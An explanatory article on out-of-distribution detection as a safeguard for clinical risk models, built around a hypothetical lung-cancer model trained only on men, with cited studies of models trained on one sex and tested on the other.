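# Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard for high-stakes predictions, with the example of a lung-cancer model trained only on men

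## What a prediction model assumes about the people it is used on

Out-of-distribution detection is a safety check for prediction models. Before anyone uses a prediction, it measures how closely the new case resembles the cases the model learned from, so that an unfamiliar case can go to a person instead. In medicine, prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, though very few prediction models reach routine use.

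Out-of-distribution detection is meant for cases like the following. Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from age, smoking history and similar facts. The model did well in testing, but every patient in its training data was a man. When the next patient is a woman, the software shows a percentage for her in the same format as it does for men. That percentage might be right, but her doctor has no evidence that it is, because nobody has compared the model's predictions with what happened to women.

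### How a model learns, and what its test score measures

Models of this kind come from supervised learning. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm searches for a function that turns the facts about each case into something close to its outcome. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out the usual procedure. Write x for the facts about a patient, y for the outcome (1 if he developed lung cancer, 0 if he did not) and f(x) for the model's prediction. A loss function L measures the error in each case, and a common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². If the model gives a man a risk of 0.2 and he develops cancer, the loss is 0.64; if he stays healthy, it is 0.04. From a family of candidate functions, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest average loss over the n training cases:

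R̂(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Developers want to minimise the average loss over everyone the model will ever assess. They cannot compute that average without data on all those people, so they minimise the average loss over the training cases instead. The crucial assumption, as Dockès and colleagues explain, is that future patients come from the same population as the training cases. The men-only model's training average includes only men, so errors on women do not add to it, however large they are, and training does nothing to correct them.

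Testing a model on cases held out from an all-male dataset does not show how well it works for women. A model can fit the quirks of its training cases too closely (overfitting), so developers set some cases aside, usually at random, and measure the error on those. If the dataset is all male, the test set is too. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from one source. This test estimates performance in the population that supplied the data, and collecting ten times as many men would only make the estimate for men more precise. A standard statistical correction gives extra weight to training cases of a kind that is rare in the data but common among future patients. Dockès and colleagues use a very similar example, a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, to show that this correction fails when the data contain no women to weight.

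Two measures, AUROC and calibration, usually summarize how well a model performs in a test. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For lung-cancer prediction, an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the model gives a man who developed the disease a higher risk than a man who did not in 80% of such pairs. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 men it gives a 10% risk develop the disease.

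A model can have a good AUROC even when its predicted percentages are wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. But its predicted risks drifted far from the actual death rate. By the end of the period, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, while only 2.8% of patients died. Doctors who order a biopsy when a risk passes a fixed level rely on the percentage itself, so a good AUROC alone is weak evidence that they can safely act on the model.

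Training data often leave out some of the people a model will be used on, and a lung-cancer model trained only on men is an extreme case. In 2017 a contest with a million-dollar prize asked competitors to predict, from a computed tomography (CT) scan, whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people scanned had to meet entry criteria, which included being a smoker and having had no recent pneumonia. Dockès and colleagues think that even a winning model with satisfying accuracy on held-out scans would most likely not be ready for hospitals, where it could mistake signs of another disease for cancer. They infer this from the entry criteria and do not report a measured failure. The contest's test set could not have shown whether they are right, because the people in it were selected by the same criteria.

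### Why the model answers anyway

The function f accepts any input in the right format. If sex is not among the inputs, the model computes the woman's risk exactly as it would for a man of her age and smoking history. Including sex hardly helps, because the training data contain only men and so give the model no information about how risk differs for women. The output may look routine even when the case is unusual. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) observes that developers design most models to return predictions, not to indicate when the data give a new case poor support.

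The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own most likely answer, may drop for such a patient, but nothing guarantees this. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* discusses classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA. Their scores do not reliably indicate whether a sample belongs with the reference data, and in rare cases the classifiers give a high-confidence answer for a type of tumour absent from training. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that a machine-learning system can keep making wrong predictions with undiminished confidence, whereas doctors are used to finding their experience inadequate and proceed cautiously when it happens.

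### Cases inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the population and measuring conditions from which the training cases came. A case from the same population, measured in the same way, is in-distribution, such as another man at the same hospital for the men-only model. A case from a different population or different conditions is out-of-distribution (OOD), as a woman would be for this model. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list age and sex among the characteristics that can define a new group of patients, and give the example of a child's chest X-ray given to a model trained on adults.

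Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because it was producing false alerts. The pandemic had changed both the hospital's mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

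Statisticians call those two kinds of change covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for any given inputs stays the same. In concept shift, the risk for the same inputs changes. If women had different smoking histories from the men in the training data, but smoking carried the same risk for both, the men-only model would be under covariate shift. If a woman and a man of the same age and smoking history had different risks, that would be concept shift.

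OOD cases also vary in how far they are from the training data. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) create near-OOD cases by splitting one dataset by a single feature, such as sex or age, and far-OOD cases by using a different dataset. The woman in the thought experiment is near-OOD because her record comes from the same hospital and has the same fields as the men's, and most of her values would be unremarkable in a man.

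*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a test in which a chest X-ray model was given a foot X-ray, a far-OOD input. The classifier's output was "No finding", which would be reassuring on a chest X-ray. A separate OOD check rejected the image, with three of its four measures past their limits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) consider near-OOD cases harder to detect than far-OOD cases like this one, and more relevant to medicine. They advise testing detectors on groups that include patients outside a study's demographic entry criteria.

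Researchers use the labels near-OOD and far-OOD in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses near-OOD for a class of image, such as a particular disease, that was missing from training, and far-OOD for a different type of image. A good near-OOD result in that sense is little evidence that a detector would notice a patient of the sex missing from training.

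### When a wrong prediction is high-stakes

A prediction is high-stakes when an error does serious harm that is hard to reverse and slow to appear. Predictions about lung cancer fit this description. Roswell Park's *Lung Cancer Survival Rates* puts five-year survival in the United States at 64.7% for cancer still confined to its original site and 9.7% for cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body. A patient whose cancer has spread can no longer have the treatment for the earlier stage. According to CDC's *U.S. Cancer Statistics Lung Cancer Stat Bite*, nearly half of American lung cancers diagnosed from 2019 to 2023 had already spread this far.

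Errors are slow to come to light when the model underestimates risk. A woman whose risk is underestimated may go home without a scan, and nothing contradicts the prediction until the tumour causes symptoms or is found by chance. If the model overestimates a man's risk, he has a scan and it is clear. Clinicians in Michigan could see the spurious sepsis alerts, but an underestimated cancer risk produces no alert.

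Chest X-rays give some idea of the delay. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,129 lung-cancer patients in Leeds whose general practitioner had requested an X-ray in the year before diagnosis. For 376 of them, the first X-ray was reported as needing no further investigation. Their median wait from X-ray to diagnosis was 204 days, against 43 days for the rest. The study looked back only one year, so it could not measure delays longer than that. Screening studies suggest that many lung cancers develop for years before anyone detects them, so a falsely low risk estimate could also go uncorrected for years.

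The delay is well documented, but its harm to patients is less certain. In the same study, Bradley and colleagues found no evidence that the patients with negative X-rays had later-stage disease at diagnosis or shorter survival. They think confounding may hide an effect, since the tumours that are easiest to see may also be the most advanced.

### The safeguard in outline

Before anyone sees the model's prediction, a detector gives the patient's record a novelty score, which is higher when the record looks less like the training data. In an example from intensive care, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* used detectors that learned to reconstruct the records of one hospital's patients. The score was the error in reconstructing a new patient's record.

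Software then flags any case whose novelty score is above a set threshold. The clinician sees the model's prediction as usual unless the case is flagged. The hospital withholds predictions for flagged cases and passes those cases to a clinician or another test, a step known as referral (or abstention, or deferral). The detector will also wrongly flag some ordinary male patients, and the share of in-distribution cases it wrongly flags is called the false alarm rate.

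Researchers often grade OOD detectors by AUROC as well. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 0.960 for the OOD check on a model that classifies slides of lung tissue. This measures how well the check separated unsuitable slides from suitable ones, not how accurately the model classifies the cancer.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model with such a check that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead. COMPOSER compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data conform to these examples, it calculates a risk, and if they do not, it labels the case "indeterminate". Over more than six million prediction windows, it gave this label to roughly 20% of the windows from non-septic patients and 8% of those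 from septic patients. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one, so the hospital still has to decide who takes the case and what they do with it.

A simple eligibility check might be enough for the woman in the thought experiment. This is a fixed rule that rejects cases outside the recorded characteristics of the training population, so it will stop her case without any novelty score if her record states her sex. Novelty scores are meant for differences that nobody thought to write a rule about. However, Lu and Ishwaran point out that a score computed from inputs alone cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. If the detector receives only her age and smoking history, and many men in the training data match her on both, her novelty score will be low whatever her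 true risk is.

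## How a lung-cancer model trained only on men can be wrong about women

Men and women can differ in the inputs a model receives, in how often they develop lung cancer, and in their risk given the same inputs. Suppose the men-only model has learned men's risk perfectly. For every combination x of age, smoking history and other inputs, its prediction f(x) equals P(y = 1 | x), the share of men with those inputs who develop the disease. If only the distribution of inputs differs between the sexes (covariate shift), the model still gives each woman the right risk, even if women develop lung cancer less often because they smoke less. It is wrong about a particular woman only if P(y = 1 | x) differs between the sexes (concept shift).

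Real models are imperfect and leave out many causes of lung cancer, so differences between men and women in inputs and disease rates can also lead to errors.

### Different inputs

*Sex differences in cancer incidence* (Khan, Papier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 470,771 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. About 60% of the women had never smoked, compared with about half of the men. The women were 162.5 cm tall on average and the men 175.6 cm. If the men's heights follow a normal distribution, a woman of average height is shorter than about 97% of the men. *Smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer in women and men* (O'Keeffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies covering 99 cohorts and about seven million people. The gap in smoking was much wider in its Asian cohorts than in UK Biobank, with typically fewer than 10% of women smoking, against more than 50%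 of men.

Women's chest X-rays and CT scans also differ from men's, because women have smaller lungs and usually more breast tissue in the image. *Gender Disparities and Lung Cancer Screening Outcomes* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2025) studied 21,062 South Koreans who had never smoked and had chosen to have a CT scan. Men's nodules (small spots in the lung) were slightly larger than women's, at 7.0 mm against 6.5 mm on average, and more of them were solid.

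These differences matter because training does little to correct errors on kinds of patient that are rare in the data. As an invented example, suppose that men and women with the same record have the same risk, and that the model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points for light smokers and 0.5 points for heavy smokers. If 10% of the men and 60% of the women smoke lightly and the rest smoke heavily, the average error is 0.75 points for men and 2 points for women, even though the model gives the same prediction to a man and a woman with the same record.

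### Different rates of disease

The gap between men's and women's lung-cancer rates varies by place and period. Worldwide, there were 32 new cases per 100,000 men and 16 per 100,000 women in 2022, according to the American Cancer Society's *Lung cancer kills more people worldwide than other cancers*. For the United States in 2026, however, the society's *Key Statistics for Lung Cancer* estimates 118,500 new cases in women and 110,910 in men.

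Most of this variation comes from smoking. *Sex specific familial risk in lung cancer through changing histologies in Sweden* notes that lung-cancer rates follow smoking rates with a delay of 20 to 30 years. Women in the United States took up smoking later than men. Among white Americans, men's lung-cancer rate was about three times women's in the 1970s and 1.3 times by 2010.

A men-only model can account for a difference in lung-cancer rates between men and women if its inputs include the cause of that difference. Khan and colleagues compared men and women of similar age, region and level of deprivation, and found that men's hazard of lung cancer (the rate at which new cases arise) was 1.23 times women's. A men-only model that used only those three inputs would therefore overstate women's risk by about a quarter. When the researchers also adjusted for smoking, height, alcohol and other factors,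 the ratio fell to 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.03), which is compatible with no difference.

The situation is different for a model that reads scans. Smoking comes before the disease, whereas a shadow on a scan is a result of it. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of people with lung cancer and in 10% of people without it, whatever their sex. If 2% of the men who have scans have cancer, the chance that a man with the shadow has cancer is

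(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14%

If 1% of the women have cancer, the same calculation gives 7.5% for a woman with an identical shadow, but a model trained on the men gives her 14%. The difference in rates produces a concept shift here, although the disease looks the same in both sexes. A hospital that knows both rates can correct the error by recalibrating the model, in this case by roughly halving the odds for every woman. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends recalibration when the incidence of a disease changes.

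Even if the predicted risks are correct, results can still differ between the sexes. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) explains that when groups differ in age or disease rates, a single cut-off will produce different shares of detected cases and false alerts in each group.

### The same inputs, a different risk

Whether a man and a woman with the same record have the same risk of lung cancer seems to depend on the country and on the type of tumour. Smoking appears to multiply the risk by about the same factor in both sexes. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that current smokers had 6.99 times the risk of non-smokers among women and 7.33 times among men. The pooled ratio of women's relative risk to men's was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.16). Results varied widely between studies, and O'Keeffe and colleagues warn that the figures may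 understate women's risk, because in most countries women took up smoking later and the full effect on them has yet to appear.

Smoking can multiply lung-cancer risk by the same factor in men and women even when their underlying risks differ. *Sex Difference and Smoking Effect of Lung Cancer Incidence in Asian Population* reports that, in Korea, current smoking multiplied the risk by 2.70 in women and 2.71 in men. But men who had never smoked had 2.41 times the risk of women who had never smoked. A model trained on those men would learn the right effect of smoking but predict more than twice the actual risk for a woman who had never smoked.

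In Britain, Khan and colleagues found that men's hazard of adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the mucus-producing cells, was 0.72 times women's after adjusting for smoking and other factors. Men's hazard of squamous-cell carcinoma, which starts in the flat cells lining the airways, was 1.41 times women's. These differences partly cancel out, which helps explain why the ratio for all lung cancers was close to 1. A men-only model could therefore predict about the right number of lung cancers among British women and still be wrong about many individual women. Adenocarcinoma also made up a larger share of lung cancers in women (59.7%) than in men (45.6%) worldwide in 2022, according to *Personal and Family History of Cancer and Primary Lung Cancer Prevalence*.

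In the United States and Europe, never-smokers account for about 20% of women's lung cancers and 2–6% of men's, according to *The Relationship between Occupation and Lung Cancer Incidence*. In China, they account for more than 80% of women's cases, according to *Lung cancer in never-smoking females* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't show that a never-smoking woman is at greater risk than a never-smoking man, because far more women than men have never smoked. In *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025) followed 30,404 people in Guangzhou. Women accounted for 320 of the 392 lung cancers among never-smokers, but about 1.5% of the never-smoking women developed the disease, compared with 2.1% of the never-smoking men, before any adjustment for age. In the Korean screening study, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference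 between never-smoking men and women in the risk of a lung-cancer diagnosis.

Even without any biological difference between the sexes, a man and a woman with identical records can have different risks if the records omit an exposure that is more common among women. Ragavan and Patel, in *The evolving landscape of sex-based differences in lung cancer*, list radon, earlier radiation treatment and fumes from cooking with coal among women's risk factors. The effect of such an exposure may be large. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that indoor coal smoke multiplies the lung-cancer risk of never-smoking Asian women by 2.9, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.1.

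Differences in diagnosis can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses chest X-rays and sex as its example. If doctors tend to diagnose one sex later, the same disease will look more severe in that sex's X-rays (a presentation disparity). If doctors apply different diagnostic criteria to the two sexes, the recorded outcomes mean different things for each sex (an annotation disparity). Adjusting for the overall disease rate fixes neither problem. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about which of these causes is present. Researchers cannot check those assumptions with a dataset that contains no women.

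### A worked example

A small invented model shows how little the men's data reveal about women. It is a logistic regression, a common type of risk model, with two inputs:

log-odds = a + w × sex + 0.05 × pack-years

Sex is 1 for men and 0 for women. One pack-year means smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The risk is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

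Every man has the value 1 for sex, so his prediction contains the sum a + w. Training on men can establish that this sum is, say, −5, but not what a and w are separately. A man with 40 pack-years has log-odds of −5 + 2 = −3, a risk of 4.7%, however the sum is split between a and w. For a woman the term with w is zero, so her prediction depends on a but not on w. A woman who has never smoked gets a risk of 0.67% if a = −5 and w = 0, but 7.6% if a = −2.5 and w = −2.5.

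Both versions give every man the same prediction, so they have the same average loss, AUROC and calibration on men. Data from more men would not help to choose between them. Park, Nam and colleagues (2013), in *Individualized Risk Prediction Model for Lung Cancer in Korean Men*, built a real men-only model from the records of 1.3 million men and tested it on 507,046 others. It ranked those men by risk well, with a C statistic (a version of the AUROC for data collected over time) of 0.871. They present it as a model for men. Even datasets this large contain no information about the value of w, because they include no women.

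What decides the woman's prediction is a technical convention in the training:

- Some statistical software drops any input that has the same value in every case. This leaves a = −5 and is equivalent to w = 0.
- Many developers add a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients to keep them from growing too large. If the penalty covers w but leaves out the constant a, the cheapest solution is again a = −5 and w = 0.
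- If the penalty covers both, the first version costs 5² + 0² = 25 units and the second costs 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. Training therefore settles on the equal split.
- Some algorithms start with all coefficients at zero and adjust them in small steps. Since sex is 1 in every training case, a and w have the same effect on the loss and move together, so the result is the equal split even without a penalty.

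The table adds a model with no constant term, which fixes a at 0.

| Training convention | a | w | Man, 40 pack-years | Woman, never smoked | Woman, 40 pack-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sex column, or penalise only w | −5 | 0 | 4.7% | 0.67% | 4.7% |
| Penalise a and w equally, or start both at zero | −2.5 | −2.5 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 38% |
| Leave out the constant | 0 | −5 | 4.7% | 50% | 88% |

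The prediction even depends on how the developers coded sex. If they had coded women as 1 and men as 0, w would be multiplied by zero in every training case and stay at its starting value of zero. The model would then predict 0.67% for the never-smoking woman under either of the first two conventions.

Suppose that her true risk is 2%, and that the hospital offers a CT scan to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 1.5%. The version with a = −5 predicts 0.67%, so she gets no scan. With a = −2.5 she gets a scan, but her predicted risk is almost four times the true figure, which might lead her doctor to order a biopsy if the scan is unclear. This version is also no better at picking out women who need a scan. Its lowest possible prediction for any woman is 7.6%, so the hospital would offer all of them a scan. With a = −5, it would offer one only to women with more than about 16 pack-years.

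Both versions rank women in the same order, by pack-years, so a test on women would reveal the difference only if it checked calibration as well as the AUROC. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the error, because the version that misses the woman gives her a 99.3% probability of not developing cancer, higher than the 95.3% for the man with 40 pack-years.

The numbers are invented, and some are more realistic than others. A true risk of 2% corresponds to a ≈ −3.9 and w ≈ −1.1, which gives a woman three times the odds of a man with the same smoking history. None of the studies above found an average difference that large in this direction, though exposure to coal smoke could produce one for a particular woman. With w = −2.5 she would have twelve times his odds, which an epidemiologist would reject immediately. The prediction of 38% for a woman with 40 pack-years would also look suspicious.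 *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* applied a real model, PLCOall2014, to participants in a large American screening trial, and only 0.05% of them had a predicted six-year risk of 20% or more. A training algorithm that receives only the men's records can't use this outside knowledge.

### Leaving sex out of the inputs

Developers might try to avoid the problem by removing sex from the model, which leaves log-odds = −5 + 0.05 × pack-years. The never-smoking woman's predicted risk is then 0.67%, the same as with a = −5 and w = 0. Removing sex amounts to assuming that men and women with the same smoking history have the same risk. The British figures for all lung cancers suggest that this may be nearly true in some populations, but data on men alone cannot confirm it.

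Removing sex from the model's inputs also makes the problem harder to notice. If sex is an input, a developer can see that every training record has the same value for it, and software can flag the first new record with a different one. Without that column, a woman's record may look just like a man's.

Several published models leave sex out. Feng and colleagues tested 12 lung-cancer models, including HUNT and OWL, which use sex, and PLCOm2012, which does not. PLCOm2012 was the most frequently used or assessed model in *Use and impact of risk-based eligibility models*, appearing in 23 of 46 studies. Its developers had data on both sexes, so unlike a model trained only on men, it learns an average of men's and women's risks. In the invented example, suppose half of the never-smokers in the training data are men with a risk of 0.67% and half are women with a risk of 2%. A model without sex would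 give them all about 1.3%, and the woman would still fall below the cut-off for a scan. To give her the right risk, the model needs training data on women and an input that separates them from men.

A CT scan can reveal a patient's sex even if the sex field is removed. Lu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Priors Guided Lung Disease Detection in 3D CT Scans*, built a system that first predicts the patient's sex from the scan and then uses a classifier trained on that sex. They were concerned about an imbalance in their training data, which included 79 men and only 5 women with squamous-cell carcinoma. If a scan model trained only on men receives a woman's scan, its prediction may depend on features that were rare or absent in training, such as breast tissue. The men's data may leave the effect of those features as undetermined as w in the small regression. A developer can look up the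 value of w, but an image model may have millions of coefficients, none of them labelled "sex".

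## What happened when medical models were trained on one sex and tested on the other

To measure how training a model only on men affects its performance in women, researchers need to test two models on the same women, one trained on men and one trained on women. Many studies instead compare one model's results in men and women, which can mislead because a disease may be easier to predict in one sex whatever the training data. Suppose a model trained only on men predicts a disease with an AUROC of 0.85 in men and 0.80 in women. If a model trained on women also reaches only 0.80 in women, leaving women out of the training data did not lower the AUROC for them.

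### Chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested how the share of women in the training data affects a model's performance on each sex. They used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They built training sets of equal size in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women. They also matched the male and female images on the number of cases of each disease, so neither a smaller training set nor a different disease rate could explain a poor result in women. They trained a neural network on each set, tested it on men and women separately, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

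Networks trained only on men were consistently worse at diagnosing women than networks trained only on women, and the same happened with the sexes reversed. The pattern held for two other network designs and for a second dataset, CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays. Averaged over all the diseases, a training set with 25% women still gave significantly worse results for women than an evenly split one. Raising the share of women above half made no significant difference to their results, which suggests that much of what a network learns from men's X-rays also applies to women.

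The size of the loss is less clear. Larrazabal and colleagues plot the AUROCs for diagnosing disease but state no average drop in the text. Statistical significance doesn't show that the drop was large, because even a small difference can be significant with 20 reshuffles of the same large dataset. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out a sex does harm, but weak evidence about how noticeable that harm would be to a doctor.

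Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, used the same two datasets with training sets of 0, 50 and 100% women. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. The sex mix again affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain all the differences between men and women. On the NIH images, networks detected pneumothorax better in men even when trained only on women. On CheXpert they detected it better in women, whatever the mix, a reversal that a difference in anatomy should not produce.

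Breast tissue was previously the main suspected cause of the gap between the sexes. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that the shadow of breast tissue can hide part of the lung and makes women's X-rays harder for radiologists to read as well. To test this explanation, Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax-detection networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever dataset was used for training, so the cause seems to be in the test images or their labels.

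One possible cause is treatment that is visible in the image. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain in the chest, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that in both datasets a network was more likely to rule out pneumothorax when the image showed no drain. It therefore did worse on patients who had the condition but no drain, and these are the patients who still need a diagnosis. If more of the men than the women with pneumothorax in a dataset already have a drain, the network will appear better at diagnosing men, even though it has learned nothing specific to men's lungs.

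### Patient records

The model in the thought experiment works from a patient's record, and the closest cross-sex test of such a model concerns liver cancer. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) used American records of 220,838 people with fatty liver disease, of whom 272 had liver cancer. They trained a neural network to predict who would develop the cancer within ten years. When cancer is diagnosed late, the record can already contain symptoms and tests that point to it, so they hid the last six months, one year, two years or four years before diagnosis and trained a separate model for each period. The table gives the AUROC for these predictions.

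| Period hidden | Women, model trained on women | Women, model trained on men | Men, model trained on men | Men, model trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.890 |
| 1 year | 0.920 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.848 |
| 2 years | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.914 | 0.873 |
| 4 years | 0.828 | 0.806 | 0.838 | 0.773 |

Li and colleagues highlight two falls, each between two models tested on the same sex: from 0.927 to 0.834 in women with two years hidden, and from 0.838 to 0.773 in men with four years hidden. All eight comparisons in the table show a fall, but the highlighted one for women is the largest of their four. With four years hidden, the fall for women was only 0.022, which is small compared with the variation between the five rounds of testing (the standard deviations were 0.101 and 0.086). Because there were so few cancers to test on, the direction of the results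 is more believable than any individual figure.

A model trained on both sexes did best, reaching 0.960 in women with two years hidden. Unlike the X-ray experiment, this one did not hold the amount of training data constant, so the gain may come partly from having more patients. The comparison may also understate what women lose when a model is trained only on men. Li and colleagues first trained the network on a separate group of 57,691 people, half of them women, and then adjusted it to the patients with fatty liver disease. If that first stage included both sexes, the "men-only" model had already been trained partly on data from women.

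In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, developed a model to give doctors 48 hours' warning of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind trained it on the records of American veterans, 94% of them male. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how researchers there reconstructed parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 stays in veterans' hospitals and 165,359 at their own. It performed worse for women in both places. Fischer (2022) reports in *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women* that it also overestimated women's risk in certain circumstances, which is a calibration error.

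The Michigan team then tried to repair the model by adding ten decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) to the original 160. They fitted the new trees to Michigan's patients, who were more evenly divided by sex. This improved performance and narrowed the gap between the sexes at Michigan, but widened the gap at the veterans' hospitals. Matching the women in the two health systems on their characteristics did not remove the discrepancy. The researchers suspect that veterans' hospitals care for men and women differently, in which case a shortage of women in the data was only part of the problem.

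### Skin lesions and brain scans

In one study of skin cancer detection, leaving women out of the training data had no clear effect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, used smartphone photographs of 1,179 skin lesions from Brazil and varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. They compared a logistic regression, which used measurements such as a lesion's asymmetry and colour, with a neural network that used the photographs themselves. For each model, they fitted straight lines to the results across the five mixes, separately for men and women and for two measures of performance. None of the eight slopes differed significantly from zero.

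That is less reassuring than it sounds, because each test set contained only 104 patients and the network's AUROC for detecting cancer in women had a standard deviation of 0.075 across runs, so a loss of two or three hundredths could easily go unnoticed. A straight line is also poorly suited to detecting the harm if most of it occurs when women make up less than half of the training data, as it did for chest X-rays. The slope nearest to significance was for the network's accuracy in women, which rose as more women were included in the training data (p = 0.04, against a threshold of 0.006 that allowed for the eight tests).

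The same network performed significantly better in men on average, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.716 in women. The logistic regression showed no significant difference. A model can therefore perform differently in men and women without evidence that the training mix caused the difference.

Pedersen and colleagues modelled their skin-cancer experiment on an earlier one that used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. In both, the sex mix of the training data had little effect on logistic regression. The neural networks in the Alzheimer's experiment generally improved for both men and women as the share of women in training rose, so leaving women out made them worse for men too. This surprised Pedersen and colleagues.

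### Lung-cancer models

No published study appears to have trained a lung-cancer model only on men and then tested it on women. The Korean men-only model was tested only on other men. The available evidence comes from models trained on both sexes or from separate models for each sex.

The best-studied model is Sybil, a neural network that estimates a person's lung-cancer risk for each of the next six years from a single CT scan. Its developers used scans from an American screening trial in which about 60% of participants were men. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* (Simon, Mikhael and colleagues, 2023) tested Sybil on 10,573 later scans of 6,127 people in a Boston health system. For predicting cancer within one year, the AUROC was 0.89 in both sexes. For two to five years, it was slightly higher in women, but the differences were not significant. For six years, it was 0.878 in women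 and 0.787 in men.

The six-year gap is weak evidence on its own. Only 124 of the women's scans and 93 of the men's had six complete years of follow-up, and a strict correction for testing six time spans would raise the p-value from 0.009 to 0.054. But *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap in the same direction for Sybil's one-year score, with an AUROC of 0.88 in women and 0.81 in men. That test used 5,911 scans from the original trial that Sybil's developers had not used for training. The two studies' one-year results differ, but neither study found that Sybil ranked women less accurately.

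This is good news for women whose scans are assessed by Sybil, but it is weak evidence about how a men-only model would perform on them, because Sybil's training data included many women. If its 26,182 training scans had the same sex mix as the trial, more than 10,000 were women's. Neither study tested a version of Sybil trained without women's scans.

Models trained mostly on men can also perform worse in women. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* reports on a model trained on 57% men, almost the same mix, which detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.882 in men and 0.837 in women. It wrongly flagged 29% of women without pneumonia, compared with 22% of men without it. The X-rays came from the NIH collection, on which Weng and colleagues had found that models could perform better in men even when trained only on women.

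In *Exploring Fairness in State-of-the-Art Pulmonary Nodule Detection Algorithms*, McCabe, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 5,290 CT scans from a London screening study to test two programs for finding lung nodules. In one experiment, they trained both programs only on men so that sex differences would not affect a comparison of white, Asian and Black participants. They reported those results by ethnic group, so the experiment does not show how the programs would perform on women. In another experiment, with both sexes in the training data, the two programs found a larger share of women's nodules (46% and 57% on average, against 38% and 49% of men's), but the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers found no clear evidence that unbalanced training data did harm, but this finding does not extend to training data with no women.

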